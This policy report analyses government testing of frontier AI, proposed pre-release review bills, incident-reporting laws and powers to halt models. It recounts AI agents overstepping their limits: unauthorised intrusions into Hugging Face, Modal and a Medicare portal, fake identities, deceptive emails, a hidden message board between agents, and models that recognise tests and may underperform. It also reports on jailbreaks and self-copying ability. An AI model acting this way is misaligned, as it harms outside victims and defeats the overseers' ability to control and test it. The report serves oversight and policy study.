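CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does most of the civilian testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That month it expanded its agreements with developers. Companies frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre. Testers can then measure what the underlying model can do, which is roughly what an attacker would get after breaking the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

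Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and publishes more of it. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. UK AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows that the model can take over a poorly defended network but is weaker evidence that it could take over a well-defended one.

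For biological and chemical weapons, testers mostly measure whether a model gives useful scientific help and whether its safeguards stop people from getting it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

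The same report covers loss of control. In tests of simplified steps that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These tests measure ability, and a model that can copy itself may never try to. Testing whether it would try is harder, because the testers have to invent a situation that gives it a reason to.

CAISI's best-documented finding on an American product concerns ChatGPT Agent, a tool released in July 2025 that operates a web browser for the user. According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the flaws privately to OpenAI, which fixed them within one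 business day.

The testers spoke directly to engineers who could fix the flaws, which is a good example of how findings should reach a developer. But CAISI used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked. It found the flaws by testing the released product, so a review scheme that ended on launch day would have missed them.

CAISI has also tested Chinese models, which it can do without permission once the weights are public. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison was useful to companies choosing a model but came too late to affect DeepSeek's releases.

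Government testers can find important problems. It is harder to tell how often their findings change a release, because CAISI has published few results from its 40-odd evaluations, and a developer that quietly fixes a problem has little reason to disclose it.

### What a review can miss

Thirty days may be too short to find a model's dangerous abilities. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models. A person who tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, possible gaps in the June order include a review period that is too short, criteria that cover too few models, and developers declining to take part.

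Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that, in about 13% of conversations in an automated safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked artificial. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some experiments. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model would act outside its instructions. It matters less for tests of ability, in which the model is openly asked to attack a practice network, although a model could in principle underperform on purpose. Realistic tests help, as do records of how the developer's own staff have used the model, but a 30-day review of a launch-ready model might include neither.

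Testing also needs people and money, and the June order relies on existing budgets. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the House discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Congress has not passed the draft, and if it did, it would still have to appropriate the money.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside laboratories lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about classified tests, but most of the work of checking a model's ordinary safeguards requires no classified information, and independent testers could do it instead of the government.

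A test result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, surveyed improvements made after the main training, such as giving a model tools or teaching it to check its own work. Most improved performance on the relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model that fell just below a hacking threshold in March could therefore exceed it in June with new tools and the same weights.

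Lastly, the test itself can cause harm. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important safeguards for a hacking evaluation. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, so 19 overstates the number of separate incidents. It is now building stricter network controls.

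Around the same time, Irregular, an outside firm running a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, accidentally left the model with internet access, and it broke into another company's systems. Any law that sends more models to more testers would have to set rules for how the testers contain them. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the federal government will lose much of what it could learn from the British institute.

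### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer has argued for compulsory review since the day of the June order. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he accepted that responsible companies had worked with the government over Mythos but said that the country could not rely on every developer to do so. He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, the date often given for the bill, but according to MeriTalk, he and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, formally introduced it on 10 November.

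Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations defining the covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer would have to do the same before deploying a substantially modified version.

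The NSA would test for serious hacking abilities and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is wider than the June order, but it leaves out loss of control as a separate danger. During a hacking test, reviewers might notice that a model attacks computers outside its assignment, but it is unclear whether they could make a recommendation on that basis if the model posed no unusual weapons risk.

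The agency would have 30 days for its review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes one possible 30-day extension. After the review, the developer could generally deploy the model only if it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

This default would protect developers from an indefinite delay like the one Anthropic faced in June, and would put pressure on the NSA to finish. But the agency may be slowest with the models that most need attention, because an unfamiliar ability takes longer to understand. An overworked team could miss the deadline and let such a model through, or meet it by issuing a long list of cautious recommendations on day 60. The second seems more likely, since officials would be blamed for a disaster but not for a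 late product.

Recommendations made under the bill would therefore carry a lot of force. A developer that thought a recommendation was mistaken, or that it would make the product useless, would need a quick way to challenge it. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 describes an appeal process. One fairly cheap solution would be a hearing before a small panel with security clearances, with a decision within two weeks.

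The choice of the NSA is also contentious. It has cleared staff and hacking expertise that CAISI would take years to match. But Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, argued in remarks that Nolan quotes that AI governance belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA's work also includes breaking into foreign computers, so it may sometimes prefer not to disclose a software flaw that a model has found. Letting the NSA run the classified tests while Commerce made the final decision and published its reasons would keep most of the benefit of using the NSA.

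### One model under both schemes

Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March 2027 and hands it to the government the same day. On 1 June, it finishes a substantial modification, such as training the model to work for much longer on hacking tasks. The dates below assume the developer uses the full voluntary process for the original model and any partner phase lasts 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6. The right-hand column assumes the bill has passed and its regulations are in force.

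| Step | Voluntary process under the June order | American AI Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer submits the original model | 1 March | 1 March |
| Government's time runs out | 31 March | 31 March, or 30 April if extended |
| Trusted partners get the model | 31 March | No separate partner phase assumed |
| Public release | 13 April | 31 March or 30 April, plus any time needed to carry out recommendations |
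| Developer finishes the modification | 1 June | 1 June |
| Public release of the modified model | 1 June if the developer does not submit it; 14 July if it repeats the whole process | 1 July or 31 July, plus any time needed to carry out recommendations |

For the original model, the compulsory scheme could be faster than the voluntary process, taking 30 days instead of 43. But a developer could skip the voluntary process, release on 1 March, and risk a letter from the Commerce Department.

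The two schemes differ more in how they treat modified models. The June order does not mention them, so the developer would have to guess whether officials expected to see the new version. Under the bill, the developer would wait 30 to 60 days each time. A company that substantially changed its model every two months could have a version under review almost continuously, though customers could keep using the previous one during the review. The effect of the delay on them would depend on how much better the new version is.

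If Commerce defined a substantial modification to include any change to the safeguards, a developer that discovered a serious jailbreak might have to wait a month before releasing the repair. A better rule would allow safety repairs to be released immediately and require a new review only when a change made the model measurably better at the dangerous tasks. The developer would have to test for this after each update, and the government would need to check a sample of the results. Without those checks, a company could avoid review by concluding that none of its changes were substantial.

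### The July breach and the gap before release

A review tied to public release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's researchers traced the breach back to early May, according to Nolan's summary of a conference talk they gave in August. The main model involved was never meant for release, so neither the framework nor the American AI Security Act would have required or even prompted OpenAI to submit that model. The June order would have let OpenAI consult officials about a model under development, but the company would first have had to decide that there was something to discuss.

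The case of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, shows that government attention before release does not solve the problem either. Officials spent late June approving customers for GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, the same day one of the company's agents broke into a customer's application on Modal. The danger that week came from tests inside OpenAI, but officials had been concerned with who could use the product.

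Government testers could probably have spotted this kind of behaviour if they had tested for it in time. In UK AISI's July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 also went beyond their assignments and acted against real targets, but by then both models were already available to at least some customers. The test would have been more useful in April, on a model still in training.

To catch such a case, a review would have to start in response to an event inside the company. The trigger could be a score on the developer's own hacking tests, or the first time the developer lets large numbers of agents run with tools and little supervision. The reviewers would need to examine the test environment as well as the model, since the agents in July got out through weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. They could ask whether agents can reach the internet or leave messages for one another, and who has the authority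 to stop the run.

Reviewing models before developers use them internally would be far more intrusive than testing finished products. A developer may train many experimental models for each one it releases, and holding every one for 30 days would nearly stop research. Reviewing the laboratory's containment once or twice a year, and again before an unusually capable model starts running there, would be more practical, but it would require legal powers over internal use that the June order does not provide.

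For now the government offers advice. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or evaluate AI agents. The practices concern "uninstructed" actions, in which an agent departs from its task without an attacker telling it to. CAISI helped write the practices under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the name change followed Trump's order on official terminology.

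National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that developers give agents as little access as possible, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. It also recommends that developers assess the risks before a training run or evaluation, and start or resume it only when the company's leadership is satisfied.

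In the July breach, a company that followed this advice would have found out what the message board was for before it resumed testing after the outage of 4 July. But the practices leave the company to judge when to resume, and OpenAI's staff did not recognise the outage as part of a safety incident.

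## Duties to report and investigate incidents

No federal law written for AI required OpenAI to tell the government about that outage, or about the break-ins that followed it. California has had a reporting law for frontier developers since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has required incident reports since August 2025. Several proposals in Congress would create a federal reporting duty.

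These rules differ more in which events they cover than in how many days they allow for reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report, but its law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer must report loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report catastrophic harm, defined by the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act, and cases where a model deceives it to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines reportable incidents in the same way.

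The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) goes further by requiring developers to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. They would also have to report some dangerous abilities before anyone had used them, and some near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The bill excludes behaviour that appears solely in a test designed to provoke it, unless the model is in production use or the behaviour suggests that it would act similarly in production. Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS.

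Reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in how long they run. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The section does not specify which start applies if they fall on different days, so a company that reported late could argue for the later one. The FRONTIER Act keeps only the reasonable-belief test, which leaves less room for that argument. Its June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an article on the LessWrong forum.

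All three also require developers to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the two states, developers may alert another suitable authority instead.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI has signed, sets out a voluntary way to meet that duty. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The limit is ten days for deaths and 15 for other serious harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused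 the harm is enough to require a report.

Two other US proposals are less precise. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published a framework under which developers would "promptly" report material incidents. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, these incidents include loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement.

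Anthropic's private draft bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would also have to report any imminent risk on a set list within 72 hours. The evaluators' duty would help if a developer stayed silent, but only if an evaluator noticed the danger and it met the high bar of being "imminent".

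| Rule | Status on 4 December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; weight theft or loss of control that kills or injures; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
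| EU AI Act and code | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 for newer models | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Catastrophic harm; weight theft; loss of control; dangerous deception | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day |
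| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Evasion of oversight; unauthorised access; weight theft; dangerous abilities; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Department | $2 million per violation per day |
| Cantwell's framework | Proposal | Material safety and security incidents | "Promptly" | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Major incidents (developers); imminent listed risks (evaluators) | 72 hours for evaluators | Commerce Department | Linked to worldwide revenue in its June proposal |

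Enforcement in Europe began a year after the duties took effect, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Illinois lawmakers have also passed a bill similar to the existing state laws. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the June draft in Congress.

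### What happens to a report

The first report can be short. In California and New York, it must give the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The FRONTIER Act requires much the same information and lets Commerce add to the list by regulation. Moran's bill also requires information about failed safeguards and suspected attackers, and updates as the developer learns more. None of the four texts itself requires the developer to attach its logs.

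California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and Moran's bill exempts them from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need to know, but it lets state attorneys general sign up to receive the reports, so dozens of offices could get copies.

California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for those developers, a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would apply to every frontier developer and increase with each day of delay.

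The recipients of incident reports have few duties. The state offices and Commerce must review each developer's report and publish or send on anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 and may show how many reports developers made in SB 53's first year. Moran's bill would also make Commerce inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent or ongoing serious harm. But none of the four texts requires the recipient to warn other developers, who may be running similar tests with the same weakness.

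### Two incidents under these rules

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) cites this case and the Hugging Face breach as signs of what autonomous agents could mean for essential government services.

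The deadlines below assume that each rule was in force. The Medicare range covers discovery dates from 1 August to 31 August. The Hugging Face deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

| Rule | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No report required | Probably no report required; 4 August if the agents' deception was serious enough |
| RAISE Act | No report required | Probably no report required; 23 July on the same condition |
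| EU AI Act and code | Doubtful; 6 August to 5 September if it counts | Doubtful; 25 July if it counts |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably loss of control; 4 August to 3 September | Probably loss of control; 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if Commerce had designated the model; 8 August to 7 September | Yes, on the same condition; 27 July |
| Cantwell's framework | Probably; no fixed date | Probably; no fixed date |
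| Anthropic's draft | Depends on what counts as "major" | Depends on what counts as "major" |

The state laws cover neither case because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. OpenAI could have lost control of hundreds of agents for a week without having to report it to California. The deception category might still apply to the Hugging Face breach, but the evidence that the agents meant to deceive anyone is mixed.

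It is also doubtful whether Europe's rule applies, but for a different reason. The AI Act does not cover research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale by then, so its small part in the attack might have triggered the duty if OpenAI was offering it in Europe. In the Medicare case, it is also unclear whether an intrusion in Australia would concern the AI Office.

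Under the FRONTIER Act, the Medicare report would have been due by 3 September at the latest. If OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 1 August and told Commerce only on 10 September, it would have been 37 days late and could have faced a penalty of up to $37 million. But nothing in the state laws, the FRONTIER Act's reporting clauses or Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, whose files the agent had opened. A duty to notify the owner of an affected system would be simple to add.

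In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, ahead of every deadline in the table. The deadlines might have mattered earlier, when an OpenAI team noticed the agents' behaviour in late May. If that behaviour amounted to loss of control, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have passed by about the start of June. Moran's bill would have covered the behaviour more clearly, because it names attempts to circumvent safeguards, and a report would have been due in early June. Commerce could then have asked OpenAI about the message board a month before the agents attacked anyone outside the company.

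OpenAI could have replied that a few engineers had noticed something odd and that the company had not yet formed any belief about it. Courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer, but a regulation should say so explicitly. Otherwise a company would have a reason to keep such observations from its lawyers.

### Late detection

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the intrusion and the notice to Australia. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for at least the first 44 of those days, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. Cutting California's 15-day deadline to New York's 72 hours would shorten the delay after discovery by at most 12 days.

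A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident can give developers a reason to look less closely. A company that reads its agents' logs every evening will find more incidents, and have to file more reports, than one that reads them only after a complaint.

The remedy is a separate duty to look for incidents. A law could require developers to keep complete logs of any agent that can reach the internet, and to check them for unauthorised access within, say, a week. Having people read every log would be expensive, but automated monitors could do most of the reading and pass suspicious cases to staff. A developer that skipped the checks would break the law even if it did not know of any incident.

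Outsiders, including victims, often notice an incident before the organisation involved does. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that 57% of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024 had learned of them from someone else. Hugging Face had spotted its attacker by 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all provide for reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one. But the agencies "may" review those reports and are not required to. A better rule would have the agency ask every frontier developer to search its logs when a credible victim reports an attack by unknown AI agents.

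SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. The May behaviour could have appeared in such a summary if OpenAI had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects employees who manage these risks if they go to the authorities, but only if they reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the New York law lacks whistleblower protection.

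### Investigation after the report

A report gives officials the company's first account, which may be wrong. To check it, an investigator needs the agents' logs and the staff's messages. With the model's weights and a copy of the test environment, the investigator can also rerun the event with one condition changed to see whether it recurs, which air-crash investigators cannot do.

This evidence is easily lost. OpenAI's staff lost the agents' first message board when they rebuilt a failed server. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is concerned that signs of a coming incident are often scattered and soon overwritten. The EU code therefore has developers continuously track and document relevant information. A preservation order issued after an incident would have come too late for the message board, but routine backups could have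 saved it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an example of a permanent investigator. An aircraft's operator must notify the board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and records. The board can issue subpoenas, and it decides what to examine. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers, who know the aircraft best, but the board directs their work and excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers. It usually publishes preliminary facts within about 30 days and a probable cause after a year or two. Its recommendations are not binding, and nobody may use its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

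METR and Redwood had none of those powers when they reviewed the July breach at OpenAI's invitation. Under the NTSB's rules, OpenAI's engineers would still have helped, but the investigators would have set the limits instead of the company. The NTSB also has weaknesses. Companies that lend it staff have an interest in the result, and its independence from the White House is less secure than it once seemed, because President Trump dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

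The closest federal equivalent for hacking was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts under the Department of Homeland Security. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it studied. It still produced at least one very useful investigation, into how hackers linked to China stole US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud in 2023. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It also found a problem that an investigator who accepted Microsoft's published account would have missed. Microsoft had left a public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months after realising that it was inaccurate, and corrected it in March 2024 after repeated questions from the board.

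President Biden had created the board by executive order. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A body for AI incidents would need to be established by statute to be safer from a similar dismissal.

The current bills do not create a duty to investigate incidents. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department demand records, take sworn testimony and conduct investigations, but only to establish whether a developer had complied with the bill. Officials would therefore have a weaker basis for asking why OpenAI's containment failed than for checking whether the company reported on time.

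The FRONTIER Act would give licensed private assessors access to the records, staff and systems of very large developers. At least every six months, the assessors would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, and disclose any material limits on their access. This is better than an invited review. But the developer would still choose and hire the assessor, and an assessor who had approved the company's safeguards a few months before they failed would be a poor choice to investigate the failure.

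Some proposed incident regimes would also start too late. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime (2025)* proposes a mandatory regime for deployed models, which would exclude a model that a developer uses only in its laboratory. StateScoop describes a framework in which officials, developers and industry experts would jointly investigate the root causes of incidents, as in aviation, but only after an AI system had caused direct harm.

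### Whether protection from punishment raises reporting

A developer that reports an incident gives the government evidence that could be used against it. To address this, Moran's bill would bar the use of a report in court against the company that filed it. Governments also could not use the information to regulate or punish that company, although they could still act on evidence they obtained independently. The FRONTIER Act's reporting clauses contain no such protection.

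Evidence that protecting people who report incidents increases reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. Before 2001, controllers who reported their own mistakes risked prosecution and press coverage. A new law then made it an offence not to report, protected those who reported from punishment and kept their names confidential. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Nørbjerg's *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control* (2003). The comparison had no control group, and the law changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of protection from punishment. Still, the increase is too large to be explained by chance or more air traffic.

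The United States has a voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who files within ten days can avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident or the pilot had another recent violation. The system now receives more than 100,000 reports a year, so people will use a protected system, but it is unclear how many would have reported without the protection.

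Evidence from cybersecurity is less encouraging about companies. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for withheld ones. The paper concluded that managers tend to hide the more serious attacks. Part of the gap may reflect investors' anger at the concealment, and attacks that stayed hidden are missing from the data. But a company whose share price could fall that much will not report candidly merely because a regulator promises not to fine it.

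A federal programme for sharing signs of hacking also suggests that legal protection is not enough to keep information flowing. Since 2015 the law has protected companies from liability when they share these signs with the government. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number shared through the programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protection had not changed. The fall was partly due to one federal agency no longer contributing.

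The aviation schemes protected individual pilots and controllers, whereas Moran's bill protects the company. The engineer who noticed the message board might fear a manager more than a prosecutor. A better copy of the Danish law would protect employees who report, inside the company or to the government, and punish the company heavily if it stays silent. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours combining compulsory reports with other channels. A bill from Representative Deborah Ross would support voluntary reports of AI flaws.

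### Too many reports, leaks and sanctions

Short deadlines and vague triggers encourage companies to report more incidents than they need to. After the EU's data-protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches in 2018, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to its staff, that they did not need to report their breach. Moran's bill could have the same problem, because AI agents try to get round safeguards quite often in testing. A developer running thousands of agents could have to report to Commerce every day.

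Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so the number of reports should be manageable. NASA's analysts screen far more reports from aviation. Commerce could require prompt reports when an agent reaches a real outside system or defeats an important control, and accept a monthly list of lesser attempts. Moran's bill would allow this, since it tells Commerce to limit unnecessary burdens and requires faster reports only for imminent or continuing dangers. Collecting too few reports is a more serious error than collecting too many. California's injury requirement spares its office many trivial reports, but it would also have kept the office from receiving reports of the two best-known incidents of 2026.

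Leaks are a more serious objection. An attacker who obtained a collection of incident reports would learn which developers had weak containment and which tricks had worked. In January 2024, hackers broke into a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence that they had stolen data, but it had to warn the plants of a possible theft. The first report of an AI incident should therefore describe what happened and who was affected but omit the working details of an attack, which investigators can inspect on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act could also give state attorneys general a summary instead of the full report.

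After the June restriction on Anthropic's models, developers have good reason to fear sanctions when deciding whether to report a flaw. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a developer could ignore repeated warnings and then protect itself by reporting the disaster. Moran's wording partly avoids this by leaving the company liable where independent evidence exists. But its ban on using reports to "regulate" a developer is too broad. If a report showed that a company's test environments leaked, Commerce should be able to require better ones without first finding the leak another way.

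The bill does let the government use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, so a developer that reported a dangerous model could still lose the right to run it if Congress gave an official the power to order that.

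## Proposed powers to halt a model

Several proposals would create a power to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the commerce secretary, the AI Kill Switch Act to the secretary of homeland security, and Anthropic's private draft bill to a federal judge. The proposals also differ on what the decision-maker must find to issue an order, what the order can stop, how long it lasts and how a developer can challenge it.

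| Proposal | Who decides | On what finding | What it can stop | How long | How to challenge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Training, internal use, release | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court in Washington |
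| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk on the same scale | Release or use | No term reported | In front of the judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A "covered incident" has happened | Running the model and users' access to it; training not named | No limit | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court in Washington |
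| Senate draft | Still under negotiation in September | The model is unsafe | Release | No term reported | Federal court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the law itself | None for each model | Release of superintelligence; advanced development | Development pause lasts until a new agency exists | Presumably a constitutional lawsuit |
| Dario Amodei's essay | Government | The model passes a capability threshold without matching safety | Training, release | Until safety catches up | No route reported |
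| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's essay | AI developers, by agreement | The model reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards | Progress past the threshold | Until the developer shows safeguards | No route reported |

Amodei of Anthropic and Altman and Brockman of OpenAI published their essays on 30 November 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Legislation before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives someone help with a weapon beyond what public sources offer, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

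The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Under the literal wording, only the risk has to be present, not the harm, so a model that might cause a disaster in two years could qualify today. A developer would argue that "imminent" must require more than that, and a court might well agree. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

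An order comes in two stages. The first is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect at once. Before issuing one, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip this if the danger is too urgent and he explains why in writing. If he serves the order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest, and the provisional order lapses by 15 April. If he upholds it after the hearing and makes a full written finding, he can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. He can renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

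Each order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June contained no such conditions. An order can also be narrow, for example by restricting some users or letting the model run only with specified safeguards.

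Orders automatically cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the clause might not have stopped Lutnick's use of export controls, because he gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Anthropic would have had to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of his real reason. An official could therefore try to avoid the bill's hearings and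 deadlines by citing a different reason.

### The bill's compulsory audits

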